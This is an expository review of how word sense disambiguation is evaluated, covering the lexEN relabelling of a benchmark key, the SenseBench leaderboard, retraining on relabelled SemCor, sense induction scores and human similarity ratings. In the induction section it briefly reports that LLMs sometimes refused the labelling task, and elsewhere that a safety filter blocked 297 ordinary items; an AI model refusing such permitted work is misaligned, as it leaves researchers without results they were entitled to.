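If 4% of the labels in a key are wrong, they could account for half of the apparent errors of a system that misses 8% of the items, though they hardly matter for one that misses 20%. Philippov and colleagues therefore checked the 2022 key again. Most of them work at Glite, a company building an English dictionary for language learners.

Having experts review all 4,917 items would have cost too much, so the researchers ran GPT-5.5 in eight configurations and flagged the 363 items on which at least six configurations disagreed with the existing label. Three professional lexicographers then chose the best sense for each item or declared that no answer was possible, without seeing the existing label or one another's choices. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label.

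| Outcome of the review | Items |
|---|---|
| Label changed | 211 |
| Label confirmed | 96 |
| Item removed because at least two reviewers found it unanswerable | 27 |
| Item removed because no two reviewers agreed on a sense | 29 |
| Total | 363 |

One of the unanswerable items is about political leaders who would do better to stay "mute", but WordNet's only definition for the item describes people who can't speak because of hereditary deafness. The 4,554 items that GPT-5.5 hadn't disputed kept their 2022 labels without review. Philippov and colleagues call the resulting 4,861-item test lexEN.

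A typical correction concerns the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The 2022 key labeled "study" as an activity, a detailed inspection. All three lexicographers chose the written document, because the next sentence refers to "the report". GPT-5.5 had also chosen the document, so its answer counts as wrong under the 2022 key and right under lexEN. Across the test, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, a net gain of 185 out of 4,861 items, or 3.8 percentage points.

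The old label for "study" is arguable, since both an investigation and a document can focus on a microbe. Other corrections fix clear mistakes. For example, one text reported that less vomiting "was seen" in dogs given a medicine, but the 2022 label for "seen" was the sense of making certain that something happens.

### The same answers under three keys

Philippov and colleagues scored each system's answers to the 4,861 items against the original labels, the 2022 labels and the lexEN labels. The answers stayed the same, so any change in a system's score comes from the labels.

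| System | Original key | 2022 key | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

Under the original key, SANDWiCH, a specialised system from 2025, scores higher than every LLM tested, but under LexEN it scores ten points lower than GPT-5.5. A researcher relying on the original key would have concluded that the best LLMs still performed worse than specialised systems.

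SANDWiCH is also the only system whose score falls as the labels improve. It may have learned some of the original annotators' habits along with the senses, and answers based on those habits would be marked right under the original key but wrong under a better one. ConSeC's score rises slightly overall. When lexEN replaced the 2022 key, 113 of ConSeC's answers became right and 79 became wrong.

The three best LLMs score about 92% on the 2022 key, roughly what the expert in Meconi and colleagues' study scored on 400 of the same items. The finding that LLMs fall well short of an expert held for GPT-4o but doesn't hold for these models. The expert's score was probably too low too. Someone who agreed with the lexicographers on every lexEN item would score only 95.7% under the 2022 labels, because 211 of those labels differ from the lexicographers'.

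### Current models on SenseBench

Philippov and colleagues also set up SenseBench, a public leaderboard with 57 models. Its main prompt contains the sentence, the five sentences before it, the one after it, and a numbered list of candidate senses with their synonyms and examples. The model answers with the number of the sense it chooses. The table gives the best result for some model families and the cost of labelling a million words.

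| Model | lexEN accuracy | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | $10,700 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | $14,555 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | $7,227 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4% | $368 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.4% | $1,984 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.6% | $1,062 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.2% | $49 |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0% | $6 |

The dated runs of the leading models are from June and July 2026, so models released since then are missing. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked 297 of the items, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead. The top three models are too close to rank, since no difference among them is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 4,861 items, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score runs from 95.0% to 96.2%.

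The prompt matters less for strong models than for weak ones. A much shorter prompt, without the surrounding sentences or synonyms, lowered GPT-5.5's score by one point and Claude Opus 4.8's by 2.4. Shuffling the listed senses lowered the accuracy of always picking the first one from 61.6% to 25.2%, but five leading models lost only 0.2 points on average. When shuffling moved the sense a model had chosen, the model chose it again at least 93.8% of the time.

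Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.8% on lexEN, below the most-frequent-sense baseline. Philippov and colleagues compare this with another group's 55.9% for the same model on similar data and take the match as a sign that their setup doesn't inflate scores. However, Meconi and colleagues got 73.3 from this model on nearly the same items with the 2022 labels. They asked it to write out a definition, while SenseBench requires a number in a fixed format. The gap of more than 14 points is far too large to come from the labels. The format may not be the whole cause, since the prompts differ in other ways too, but the low scores near the bottom of the leaderboard may partly reflect trouble with it.

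### Did the review favour GPT-5.5?

The lexicographers could change a label only if GPT-5.5 had disagreed with it. Suppose 40 labels in a key are wrong, and GPT-5.5 disagrees with 30 of them but makes the same mistake as the key on the other 10. The review corrects the 30 disputed labels, mostly in GPT-5.5's favor, and GPT-5.5's 10 wrong answers still count as correct. An equally good model that disagreed with a different set of wrong labels would gain less.

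Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several checks. One is that Claude Fable 5 beats GPT-5.5 by 68.1% to 66.1% on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, which they think would be unlikely if the corrections favoured GPT-5.5. The published figures also include how many answers the corrections changed from wrong to right, which allows a closer check.

| Correct answers | 211 changed labels | 96 confirmed labels | All 307 |
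|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 13 | 203 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 32 | 209 |

GPT-5.5 is ahead on the labels that changed. It falls behind overall because of the 96 items on which the lexicographers kept the old label. Those items are in the set only because GPT-5.5 had rejected that label, so Claude Fable 5's lead would appear even if the review favoured GPT-5.5. For the same reason, 66% is not a good estimate of how GPT-5.5 does on difficult words in general.

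The gains of other models are better evidence, because those models didn't help to choose the items. Changing from the 2022 key to lexEN raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points, Claude Fable 5's by 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.8. Claude Fable 5 came out after GPT-5.5 had flagged the items. Most of the improvement therefore isn't specific to GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 gained 0.5 to 1.0 points more than the other two models, which is slightly more than its final lead over them, and it was marginally behind both on the 2022 key.

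LLMs also tend to make the same mistakes, so one model's gain is not fully independent support for another's. On the 307 items, the leading models agree with each other much more than they agree with the lexicographers. In a phrase about a "negotiation text", for example, three models chose the discussion itself, while all three lexicographers chose the activity or business of negotiating. If the old key and GPT-5.5 share such a mistake, the review will have missed it.

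To estimate how many errors remain, Philippov and colleagues compared the 4,554 unreviewed labels with the answers of five other model families. All five families' answers differed from the label on 16 items, and at least four did on 51 items, or 1.1%. This comparison can't reveal errors that the models share. A review of randomly chosen items could, and the researchers plan to do one.

The review had two weaknesses. The software highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had chosen as plausible, without showing the source of each choice, and nobody measured whether the highlighting influenced the lexicographers. One of the three lexicographers is also a co-author, although she could not change a label without a second vote.

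The comparison with older systems still holds. A linguist made the 2022 corrections without help from GPT-5.5, and with those labels GPT-5.5 already leads ConSeC by 7.6 points and SANDWiCH by 5.7. But a bias of half a point is enough to change the order of the top three LLMs.

### Fine and coarse senses

Many of the remaining errors involve senses that most people would hardly distinguish. To measure this, Philippov and colleagues regraded the same answers with a coarser list, which their company had developed for its dictionary. It groups 10,412 WordNet senses into 6,505 concepts. If C(s) is the concept that contains sense s, an answer is correct when

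C(answer) = C(label)

| System | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| ConSeC | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 85.2% | 93.4% |
| Most frequent sense | 61.6% | 76.6% |

With the company's grouping, about 70% of GPT-5.5's errors disappear. Some would disappear under any grouping, because merging senses can make a wrong answer right but never the reverse. As a control, the researchers merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. On the 307 reviewed items, the random groupings raised the three best LLMs' accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, and the company's grouping raised it by 19 to 22. Roughly half of the improvement therefore comes from merging senses at all, and the rest comes from the models' tendency to confuse senses that the company had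 judged to be close.

The company's interest in its own list is a reason for caution. The models' average accuracy on the 307 items rose from 66.3% to 87.0% with the company's list, but only to between 78.3% and 81.2% with three public groupings, so the 98.7% on the whole test is probably a little high. The researchers argue that their list gives higher scores because it is more realistic. On 100 words with several senses, it matched the divisions in five professional dictionaries 76.5% of the time, against 72.9% for the best public grouping.

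Experts also have trouble with the fine senses. The three lexicographers all chose the same one for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. The usual measure of agreement is κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, a pair of lexicographers agreed on 54.4% of the items. Chance agreement is below 2% under the formula used here, so κ is 0.537, which is usually described as moderate. With the company's coarse senses, all three lexicographers agreed on 63.1% of the items and κ was 0.740. A stricter calculation, which accounts for how many senses each word has, lowers the two κ values to 0.43 and 0.60.

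One disagreement was over "says" in a quotation from a scientist. WordNet has separate senses for uttering something aloud and declaring it as an opinion, and it isn't clear from the article whether he spoke or wrote. All three lexicographers understood the sentence, but two thought "utter aloud" was possible and the third chose "declare".

The 0.537 figure applies only to items that GPT-5.5 had disputed, and agreement on ordinary items is probably much higher. In *Inspicio*, Ciletti (2026) had two linguists label 150 uses of Latin and Ancient Greek verbs of perception with English WordNet senses, and their agreement was κ = 0.895. The study covers a small group of verbs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result shows that WordNet's senses don't always produce disagreement.

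Philippov and colleagues also compared how well the models agreed with the lexicographers and how well the lexicographers agreed with each other, using the 307 items kept in the test. With fine senses, κ was 0.549 between models and lexicographers and 0.600 among lexicographers, a significant difference. With coarse senses, the figures were 0.812 and 0.805. The comparison slightly favours the lexicographers, because an item was kept only if at least two of them had agreed on it.

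### Relabelling the training data

Specialised systems learned from SemCor, which also contains errors. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 of its items for $866. The new labels differed from the originals on 21% of all items and 30% of verbs. The researchers then retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else. The table shows the systems' accuracy on two human-labelled tests before and after retraining.

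| System | Original test, old training labels | Original test, new training labels | 2022 test, old training labels | 2022 test, new training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |

Imitating GPT-5.5's mistakes would not have raised the retrained systems' scores, because people chose the labels in both tests before GPT-5.5 existed. The gains are larger on the 2022 test, as expected if the original test marks some correct answers wrong. Relabelling with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave similar improvements.

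These results don't establish that 21% of SemCor's labels are wrong, since no lexicographer checked the changes. Labels from a single model may also be more consistent than labels from many people, and consistent labels are easier to learn from.

Label errors caused only part of the plateau near 80%. The researchers built a modern version of BEM that uses a newer language model and more surrounding text. On the original test, the new labels alone raised BEM's score by 3.4 points and the modern design alone by 3.2. Together they raised it by 6.0, to 83.6%. The new system scores 90.5% on lexEN and costs $0.13 per million items. This score may be slightly inflated because GPT-5.5 contributed to both the training labels and the test.

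### Rare senses

Almost all the improvement from relabelling came on items where the right answer is not the sense WordNet lists first. Accuracy on these items rose by 12 to 18 points, while accuracy on first senses fell by 0.5 to 3 points. Systems trained on the old labels had apparently learned to choose the most common sense too often. A system that does this can still get a high overall score, because the first sense is right for 61.6% of lexEN.

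Navigli considers rare senses a persistent weakness of LLMs as well. GPT-4o scored 82% on the main test and 77% on 42D, where every answer is a less common sense. He also cites a translation test built around ambiguous words. GPT-4 produced a suitable translation about 70% of the time, and about 60% in some languages. In another experiment, researchers replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one and kept the list of senses. GPT-4 then chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with about 70% on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

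The last result is weaker evidence than the others. Replacing a word also destroys the phrases it belongs to, so people would probably do worse too. All of these results also come from models of the GPT-4 generation, and the lexEN figures set a limit on how large the problem can be in newer ones. About 1,867 of lexEN's 4,861 items have an answer other than the first sense, and GPT-5.5 made about 214 errors in total. Even if every error fell on one of those items, GPT-5.5 would still be right on

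1 − 214/1,867 ≈ 89%

of them. This limit covers every sense after the first, including many that are fairly common. It doesn't rule out poor results on senses that hardly ever occur, which make up a small part of ordinary text and so of this test.

For such senses, researchers need datasets that deliberately include them, such as FEWS, which has about 101,000 training sentences and two test sets of 5,000 each. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough used FEWS in *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) to train small models to reason from neighbouring words. In a sentence about putting a "bat" back after a match, for example, "player" and "bag" indicate that the bat is sports equipment. Two models with only 4 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, including on senses that weren't in the training data.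 Rare senses therefore don't necessarily require a very large model, though GPT-4 Turbo is now an easy standard to meet.

### What the task can still diagnose

WSD began as a component of other programs. A translation system had to settle the sense of "bank" before it could choose a French word. Navigli accepts that LLMs have largely made this component unnecessary, since they translate and summarise without labelling senses first. He argues for keeping the task as a diagnostic, because a fluent translation can get a word's sense wrong with little effect on a general quality score. A sense test shows which word the model misread and which meaning it chose.

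Navigli's argument is stronger than some of its evidence. He relies partly on the gap between GPT-4o and a human expert, which newer models have closed on the 2022 key. Tests on ordinary English text now reveal few weaknesses in the best models, especially with coarse senses. His recommendations to report rare senses and specialised subjects separately, and to test more languages, are more useful because they would reveal weaknesses that an average over common English words hides.

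The model receives the definitions, so it can choose the river sense of "bank" without having known that "bank" had one. For this reason, Philippov and colleagues describe their accuracies as upper limits on what the models could do without the list of senses. According to Ciletti, standard WSD also needs an inventory of senses for the language and a record of which senses each word can have, and most languages, including nearly all historical ones, have these only in part.

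## Tests without a given list of senses

A test without a list of definitions shows whether a model can find the senses of "bank" by itself. But researchers then have no answer key and need another way to score the answers. They have compared groupings of sentences, had experts read a model's explanations, and collected ratings of how closely two uses of a word are related.

### Sorting uses into groups

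In word sense induction, a program sorts many sentences that contain the same word into groups, one for each meaning it finds, without being given the number of meanings. The groups have no names to check against a dictionary, so researchers compare the whole grouping with one based on people's sense labels.

Suppose that ten sentences contain "bank" and that the gold grouping has nine about finance and one about a river. A common score called B-cubed, written F-B³, starts from the individual sentences. A sentence's precision is the share of its group that has the same gold sense. Its recall is the share of all sentences with that gold sense that ended up in its group. Both counts include the sentence itself. If P and R are the averages over all ten sentences, then

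F-B³ = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that puts every sentence in one group gets a precision of 9/10 for each finance sentence and 1/10 for the river sentence, so P = 0.82. R is 1, and F-B³ is 0.90.

Another score, normalised mutual information (NMI), measures how much the groups reveal about the senses. A common version is

NMI = I(senses, groups) / max(H(senses), H(groups))

Here I measures how much knowing a sentence's group reduces uncertainty about its sense. H is the entropy of a grouping, which is higher when there are more groups of similar size.

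| Grouping of the ten sentences | P | R | F-B³ | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 finance, 1 river (gold) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten together | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 5 finance, 4 finance, 1 river | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Every sentence alone | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The program in the third row found the river sense but also separated the bank as an institution from the bank as a building. It scores lower on F-B³ than the program that put every use in one group, but higher on NMI. If the gold grouping were as fine as WordNet, which also separates those two senses, the third-row program would score perfectly on both measures, and the F-B³ of the single group would fall from 0.90 to 0.59.

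### LLMs against a single group per word

Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch compared LLMs with older methods and with these two trivial groupings (*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, 2025). They objected that the usual datasets, from the SemEval contests of 2010 and 2013, consist mainly of words with several senses. In ordinary text many words have only one, and a program has to find out which words these are. They therefore drew nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from SemCor, the corpus labelled with WordNet senses. The part they used for development has 15,308 uses of 1,271 words, with an average of 1.94 senses per word, compared with 3.79 in the 2010 dataset.

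Each LLM received all the sentences for a word in one prompt and had to assign each sentence a sense identifier. Of the older methods, PolyLM learns several vectors per word, while LSDP uses BERT to generate substitutes for the word in each sentence, then groups sentences with similar substitutes.

| Method | SemCor, F-B³ | SemCor, NMI | 2010, F-B³ | 2010, NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLM (large) | 73.0 | 33.6 | 49.2 | 6.2 |
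| LSDP | 71.0 | 32.1 | 52.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 29.2 | 47.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.2 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 19.4 | 49.6 | 7.3 |
| One group per word | 73.6 | 28.1 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| One group per sentence | 24.1 | 20.7 | 8.0 | 19.5 |

On the 2010 data, putting all the sentences in one group gets the best F-B³, and putting each in its own group gets the best NMI, although neither requires reading a sentence. On the SemCor data, GPT-4o is well behind the single group by F-B³ and 1.1 points ahead by NMI, a lead about as large as the variation between its runs. Mosolova and colleagues prefer F-B³ because, of the scores they considered, only F-B³ met four requirements from earlier work, including that a small error in a large group should lower the score less than many errors in small groups. That is a sensible reason, but whether GPT-4o loses to a trivial grouping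 or roughly ties with it depends on the score used.

Putting all of a word's uses in a single group scores well largely because many words have one main sense or only one sense. When the researchers clustered contextual vectors instead of prompting an LLM, the best method beat the single group on verbs, which have the most senses (67.8 against 65.7), but lost to it on adjectives, which have the fewest (77.0 against 80.0). Unlike the average, separate scores for words with one gold sense and words with several would show whether GPT-4o overlooks senses or invents them.

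The LLM scores also reflect failures that have little to do with meaning. After about 300 sentences, the Llama models began to repeat themselves or stopped. All three LLMs sometimes refused the task or asked for a list of senses. When an answer was missing, the software filled in a dummy label, which could create a false group. The larger Llama model ran in compressed form to fit on one graphics card. But the researchers had tried three answer formats on the SemCor development data and kept the best, so GPT-4o's 66.9 is, if anything, slightly high for that setup. They suggest having the model list the senses first and then assign sentences to them, or work in smaller batches.

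GPT-4o came out in 2024, and no comparable test of newer models seems to have appeared. Current LLMs choose listed senses much more accurately than GPT-4o did, so they would probably also group uses better, but whether they would beat the single-group baseline is unknown. The paper's title fits the methods it covers, but it isn't evidence about the LLMs of late 2026.

All the methods that beat the single group used a dictionary. On the separate test set, the best of them scored 76.0, compared with 74.4 for the single group and 74.0 for the best method without a dictionary. The top-scoring method used Wiktionary's example sentences and the number of senses Wiktionary gives for each word, so it had part of the information in the list of senses that the test leaves out.

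### Replacing the gold grouping

Gold groups taken from WordNet raise the same problem of granularity as WiC's labels. *ShadowSense* (Herman and Jakubíček, 2024) presents a Czech and English dataset in which several people annotate the same uses. Sketch Engine's *CoNLL-2025* task on robust word sense induction is a contest built on this idea, in which every annotator makes their own list of senses. Programs are scored on whether they put pairs of sentences in the same group or different groups, as the annotators did. Pairs on which the annotators disagreed count for less.

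One of the contest's example words is "band". The Beatles and a band of radio frequencies clearly belong in different groups. A rubber band around a cup and a band worn on a finger are less clear, since some people would treat both as loops. Under this scoring, a program loses little whether it groups that pair together or separates it. But the contest has only about 25 words per language, and Mosolova and colleagues point out that all of them have several senses. The contest therefore addresses the problem of the disputed gold grouping but not the unrealistic choice of words.

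Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, use the subject of a text in place of sense labels. The word "current", for example, usually has different senses in Wikipedia articles on electricity, economics and the oceans. Their software measures how far a model's vectors for the word separate by subject at each layer. The written word is always the same, so any separation must come from context. But it doesn't have to reflect the word's sense, since vectors for a word with one meaning, such as "increase", might also separate by subject. Running the software on such words would provide a baseline.

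The choice of layer also affects the results. Marques and colleagues cite work by Scott and colleagues on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. In those models, the vectors for two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again by the last ones, but the models' predictions stayed different. A researcher who clustered only the last layer could therefore miss a distinction the model makes.

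### Explaining a word freely

Researchers can also ask an LLM to explain what a word means. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, where GPT-4o did worse than an expert at choosing from listed senses, Meconi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B about 550 sentences without definitions. The models had to write a dictionary-style definition of a word as used in the sentence, explain its meaning in any form, or write three new sentences using it in the same sense.

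An expert in word meaning marked the results. A definition counted as correct if it was at least as good as WordNet's, or if its only fault was being too specific. An explanation counted if the expert rated it "good", but not if it was borderline. New sentences counted if all three used the word in the same sense, even if they copied the structure of the original. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the standard English test and on 42D, the set of less common senses from 42 subject areas.

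| Task | GPT-4o, standard | Llama, standard | GPT-4o, 42D | Llama, 42D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 90.3 | 85.0 | 81 | 73 |
| Free explanation | 96.0 | 95.8 | 97.3 | 83.8 |
| Three new sentences | 93.3 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 81.1 |

Llama achieved the highest score, 98%, when explaining words in 100 newly collected sentences from the news. By comparison, GPT-4o chose the right definition from a list 82.3% of the time on the standard test. The researchers conclude that answers in the models' own words reveal more of the models' knowledge. GPT-4o's lead on 42D is less certain than the percentages suggest, because they are based on 37 items and a gap of 13.5 points in the explanations is only five answers.

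Some of the improvement comes from more lenient marking. An explanation can fit several neighbouring senses and still satisfy a reader, whereas a choice from a list is either right or wrong. GPT-4o's score on the standard test would also fall from 90.3% to 79.5% if definitions that were too specific counted as failures. A third of its sets of new sentences followed the pattern of the original sentence. A model can produce such sentences by changing a name or an object, which takes less understanding than using the word in a new context. If those sets counted as failures, the score for new sentences would fall from 93.3% to 59.8%.

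The experiment still depends on WordNet, because the judge compared each definition with WordNet's. In a sentence about legal challenges to a law, GPT-4o defined "law" as a system of rules that institutions create and enforce. WordNet's label was the sense of a legal document, and Meconi and colleagues call the answer a gross hallucination. The answer is wrong, since the challenges were to one particular law, but it gives a closely related sense. GPT-4o failed more clearly on "ringer", which meant someone who rings church bells, when it used the word for chess players sitting in silence.

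A second expert marked 100 of the items. Agreement between the two experts, corrected for chance, was 0.79 for definitions, 0.80 for explanations and 0.92 for new sentences. This agreement is good, but disagreement over a few borderline answers matters when the error rate is only 4%. SemBench replaces the judge with a program that compares definitions, which is cheaper but adds the program's own errors.

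### "Newspaper" and regular polysemy

Linguists call a word's polysemy regular when at least one other word has senses that differ in the same way. "Newspaper" can mean an organisation, which can fire its editor, or an object, which can get wet in the rain, and "magazine" has the same two senses. "Chicken" and "lamb" can each mean an animal or its meat, and "bottle" can mean a container or its contents. The two meanings of "bat" follow no such pattern. Haber and Poesio (2024), in their survey *Polysemy*, cite a study that found 27 regular English patterns in 14 other languages as well.

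WordNet lists all of a word's senses on one level and doesn't record whether they are related. A multiple-choice test based on it therefore counts confusing a newspaper company with a printed newspaper as the same error as confusing the animal bat with a wooden bat. People treat these pairs differently. Most would accept "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and got wet from the rain", but "The bat hibernated in an attic and came from a single piece of wood" sounds like a joke.

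Haber and Poesio measured this with nearly 18,000 judgements. Some participants read two sentences containing the same word and rated how similar its uses were. Others read the two sentences combined into one, like the newspaper sentence above, and rated how acceptable the combined sentence was. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Uses of the word | Similarity | Acceptability of the combined sentence |
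|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Related senses were rated much closer to "same" than to "different", but individual pairs ranged from nearly identical to unrelated. A yes-or-no question like the one in WiC can't record the degrees in between. "Newspaper" and "magazine" had similar patterns of ratings across their senses, but many other words didn't follow a common pattern.

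Similarity scores computed from BERT's vectors correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.21 for a baseline built on word2vec. BERT clearly separated unrelated meanings, but its scores for related senses largely overlapped with those for uses in the same sense. People's ratings for those two groups are also close, so the overlap isn't necessarily a fault.

Grading senses is an older idea than these models. Haber and Poesio quote Katrin Erk, Diana McCarthy and Nicholas Gaylord, who argued in 2013 for studying word meaning "without presupposing hard boundaries between usages". In earlier work, Erk and her colleagues had annotators rate how well every WordNet sense of a word fitted a sentence, on a five-point scale. The 2013 SemEval contest reused some of that data for practice, and Mosolova and colleagues calculate that an average of 4.97 senses applied to each use in it. In the contest's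 test data, which its organisers annotated on a four-point scale, the average was 1.12. The words and annotators were different, but so large a gap suggests that the number of senses judged to fit a use is not stable.

### Ratings for 112 words in context

A rating can also reflect other differences between two sentences. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) reduces this problem by changing as little as possible between sentences. Each of its 112 words appears in four short sentences, two for each meaning, such as "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". This gives six pairs per word and 672 in total. Seventy-seven students rated how related the two uses were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The median was 4 for uses in the same sense, 2 for related senses and 0 for unrelated meanings. The average correlation between one student's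 ratings and the mean of the others' was 0.79. Trott later used these ratings to compare GPT-4 with small groups of people.

BERT's vectors correlated with the ratings at 0.58 and ELMo's at 0.53. Together, the two models explained 37% of the variation in the ratings. Dictionary information about whether the uses had the same sense and whether the word's meanings were related explained 66%. The models underestimated how similar people found uses in the same sense and overestimated how similar they found unrelated meanings. Trott and Bergen used ordinary cosines, which a few dimensions can dominate, so correcting for this might have narrowed the gap.

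These results support both sides of the argument over sense lists. The dictionary categories alone explained 66% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the models' cosines raised this to 71%, so the ratings contain differences that the categories don't capture. For instance, "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" are closer than "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere", although both pairs count as related senses. The ratings alone were enough to predict, for 87% of pairs, whether the dictionaries treated the two uses as the same sense. People seem to have rough categories, with degrees of closeness within and between them.

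The scores also depend on whether the context comes before or after the ambiguous word. Related senses got a middling rating in RAW-C but a high one in Haber and Poesio's data. Haber and Poesio suggest that this is because "marinated" comes before "lamb" and settles its meaning, while the meaning of "The newspaper" stays open until the reader reaches the rest of the sentence. The two studies also used different words and asked different questions (relatedness and similarity), so order may not fully explain the gap.

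For LLMs that process text from left to right, the test works only if the context that distinguishes a word's senses comes before the word. In Haber and Poesio's two sentences, that context comes after "newspaper", so the word's vector is the same in both, as with "bug" in the earlier example. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of the Pythia family of LLMs, therefore used only RAW-C's 504 noun pairs and left out the verbs, whose context comes after them, as in "broke the promise".

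### Measuring what changes between senses

A similarity rating shows how similar two uses of a word are, but not how they differ. Bruera, Zamani and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables*, measured the differences directly. They combined each of 25 nouns with four verbs, two for an abstract sense ("manage the newspaper") and two for a concrete one ("open the newspaper"). Twenty-five people rated how concrete the noun was in each of the 100 phrases and how strongly it involved sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste.

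The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict these ratings from vectors. The best vectors, from an LLM called XGLM, gave predictions that correlated with the real ratings at 0.77 on average. FastText, a static embedding, reached 0.74. The static method also had context, because it averaged the vectors of the verb and the noun, which may explain why the gap is so small for a test of words in context. The researchers had also picked XGLM's size and layer by its results on these phrases, which could account for some of its lead.

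They also tested whether the predictions could tell the senses apart. If a and p are the real ratings of two phrases with different senses, and â and p̂ are the predictions, the answer counts as correct when

|â − a| + |p̂ − p| < |â − p| + |p̂ − a|

As an invented example, suppose "open the newspaper" has a concreteness of 0.9 and "manage the newspaper" 0.3, and the method predicts 0.7 and 0.5. The predictions differ from the ratings by a total of 0.4 when paired correctly and 0.8 when swapped, so the method has matched the phrases correctly. Guessing succeeds half the time. XGLM got 88% right using concreteness but only 67% on average over all six ratings, and Bruera and colleagues conclude that polysemy is still hard to capture. The average is a poor basis for that conclusion because it includes ratings that hardly differ between the senses. For example, neither opening nor managing a newspaper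 has much to do with taste, and XGLM got 35% right using taste.

The 88% score has the opposite problem. The researchers took the verbs from lists of very concrete and very abstract verbs, so a program could predict the noun's rating from the verb alone. It could ignore "newspaper" and learn only that "open" is more concrete than "manage". Making predictions from the verb's vector alone would show how much of the score depends on the noun's meaning.

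### Using disagreement as data

Averaging ratings hides disagreement, as in the earlier example of raters split over "bank" and "shore". *CoMeDi Shared Task* (Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict such disagreement. Its data come from seven languages and use a four-point scale of relatedness in meaning. Two mentions of a person's arm are identical (4), a person's arm and the arm of the Statue of Liberty are closely related (3), a person's arm and an arm of the sea are distantly related (2), and a person's arm and "arms" in the sense of weapons are unrelated (1).

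Teams had to predict the median rating of each pair and, as a separate task, the average difference between raters. For ratings of 2, 3 and 2, the differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.67. The teams predicted the median fairly well and disagreement poorly. The organisers had made the median easier to predict by removing every pair on which two raters differed by more than one point. Disagreement was poorly measured because the English pairs had only 2.3 raters on average. The difference between two people's answers is a very rough estimate of how much people in general disagree, so even a perfect model of human disagreement would score badly on this task.

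### One pair of sentences, three kinds of answer

The formats test different things when a model reads about one newspaper that fired its editor and another that got wet. In induction, the model has to notice that the word may have two senses, which no multiple-choice question requires. But the gold grouping determines whether the sentences belong in two groups, so a model that understands both can still lose marks. In an explanation, the model can show that it knows the first newspaper is a company without having read a definition that says so, but a judge has to decide whether "a publication that employs journalists" is close enough. Only a rating lets the model answer that the uses are different but related. A rating of 0.7 may match the human average exactly, but it doesn't show that the model knows what either newspaper is.
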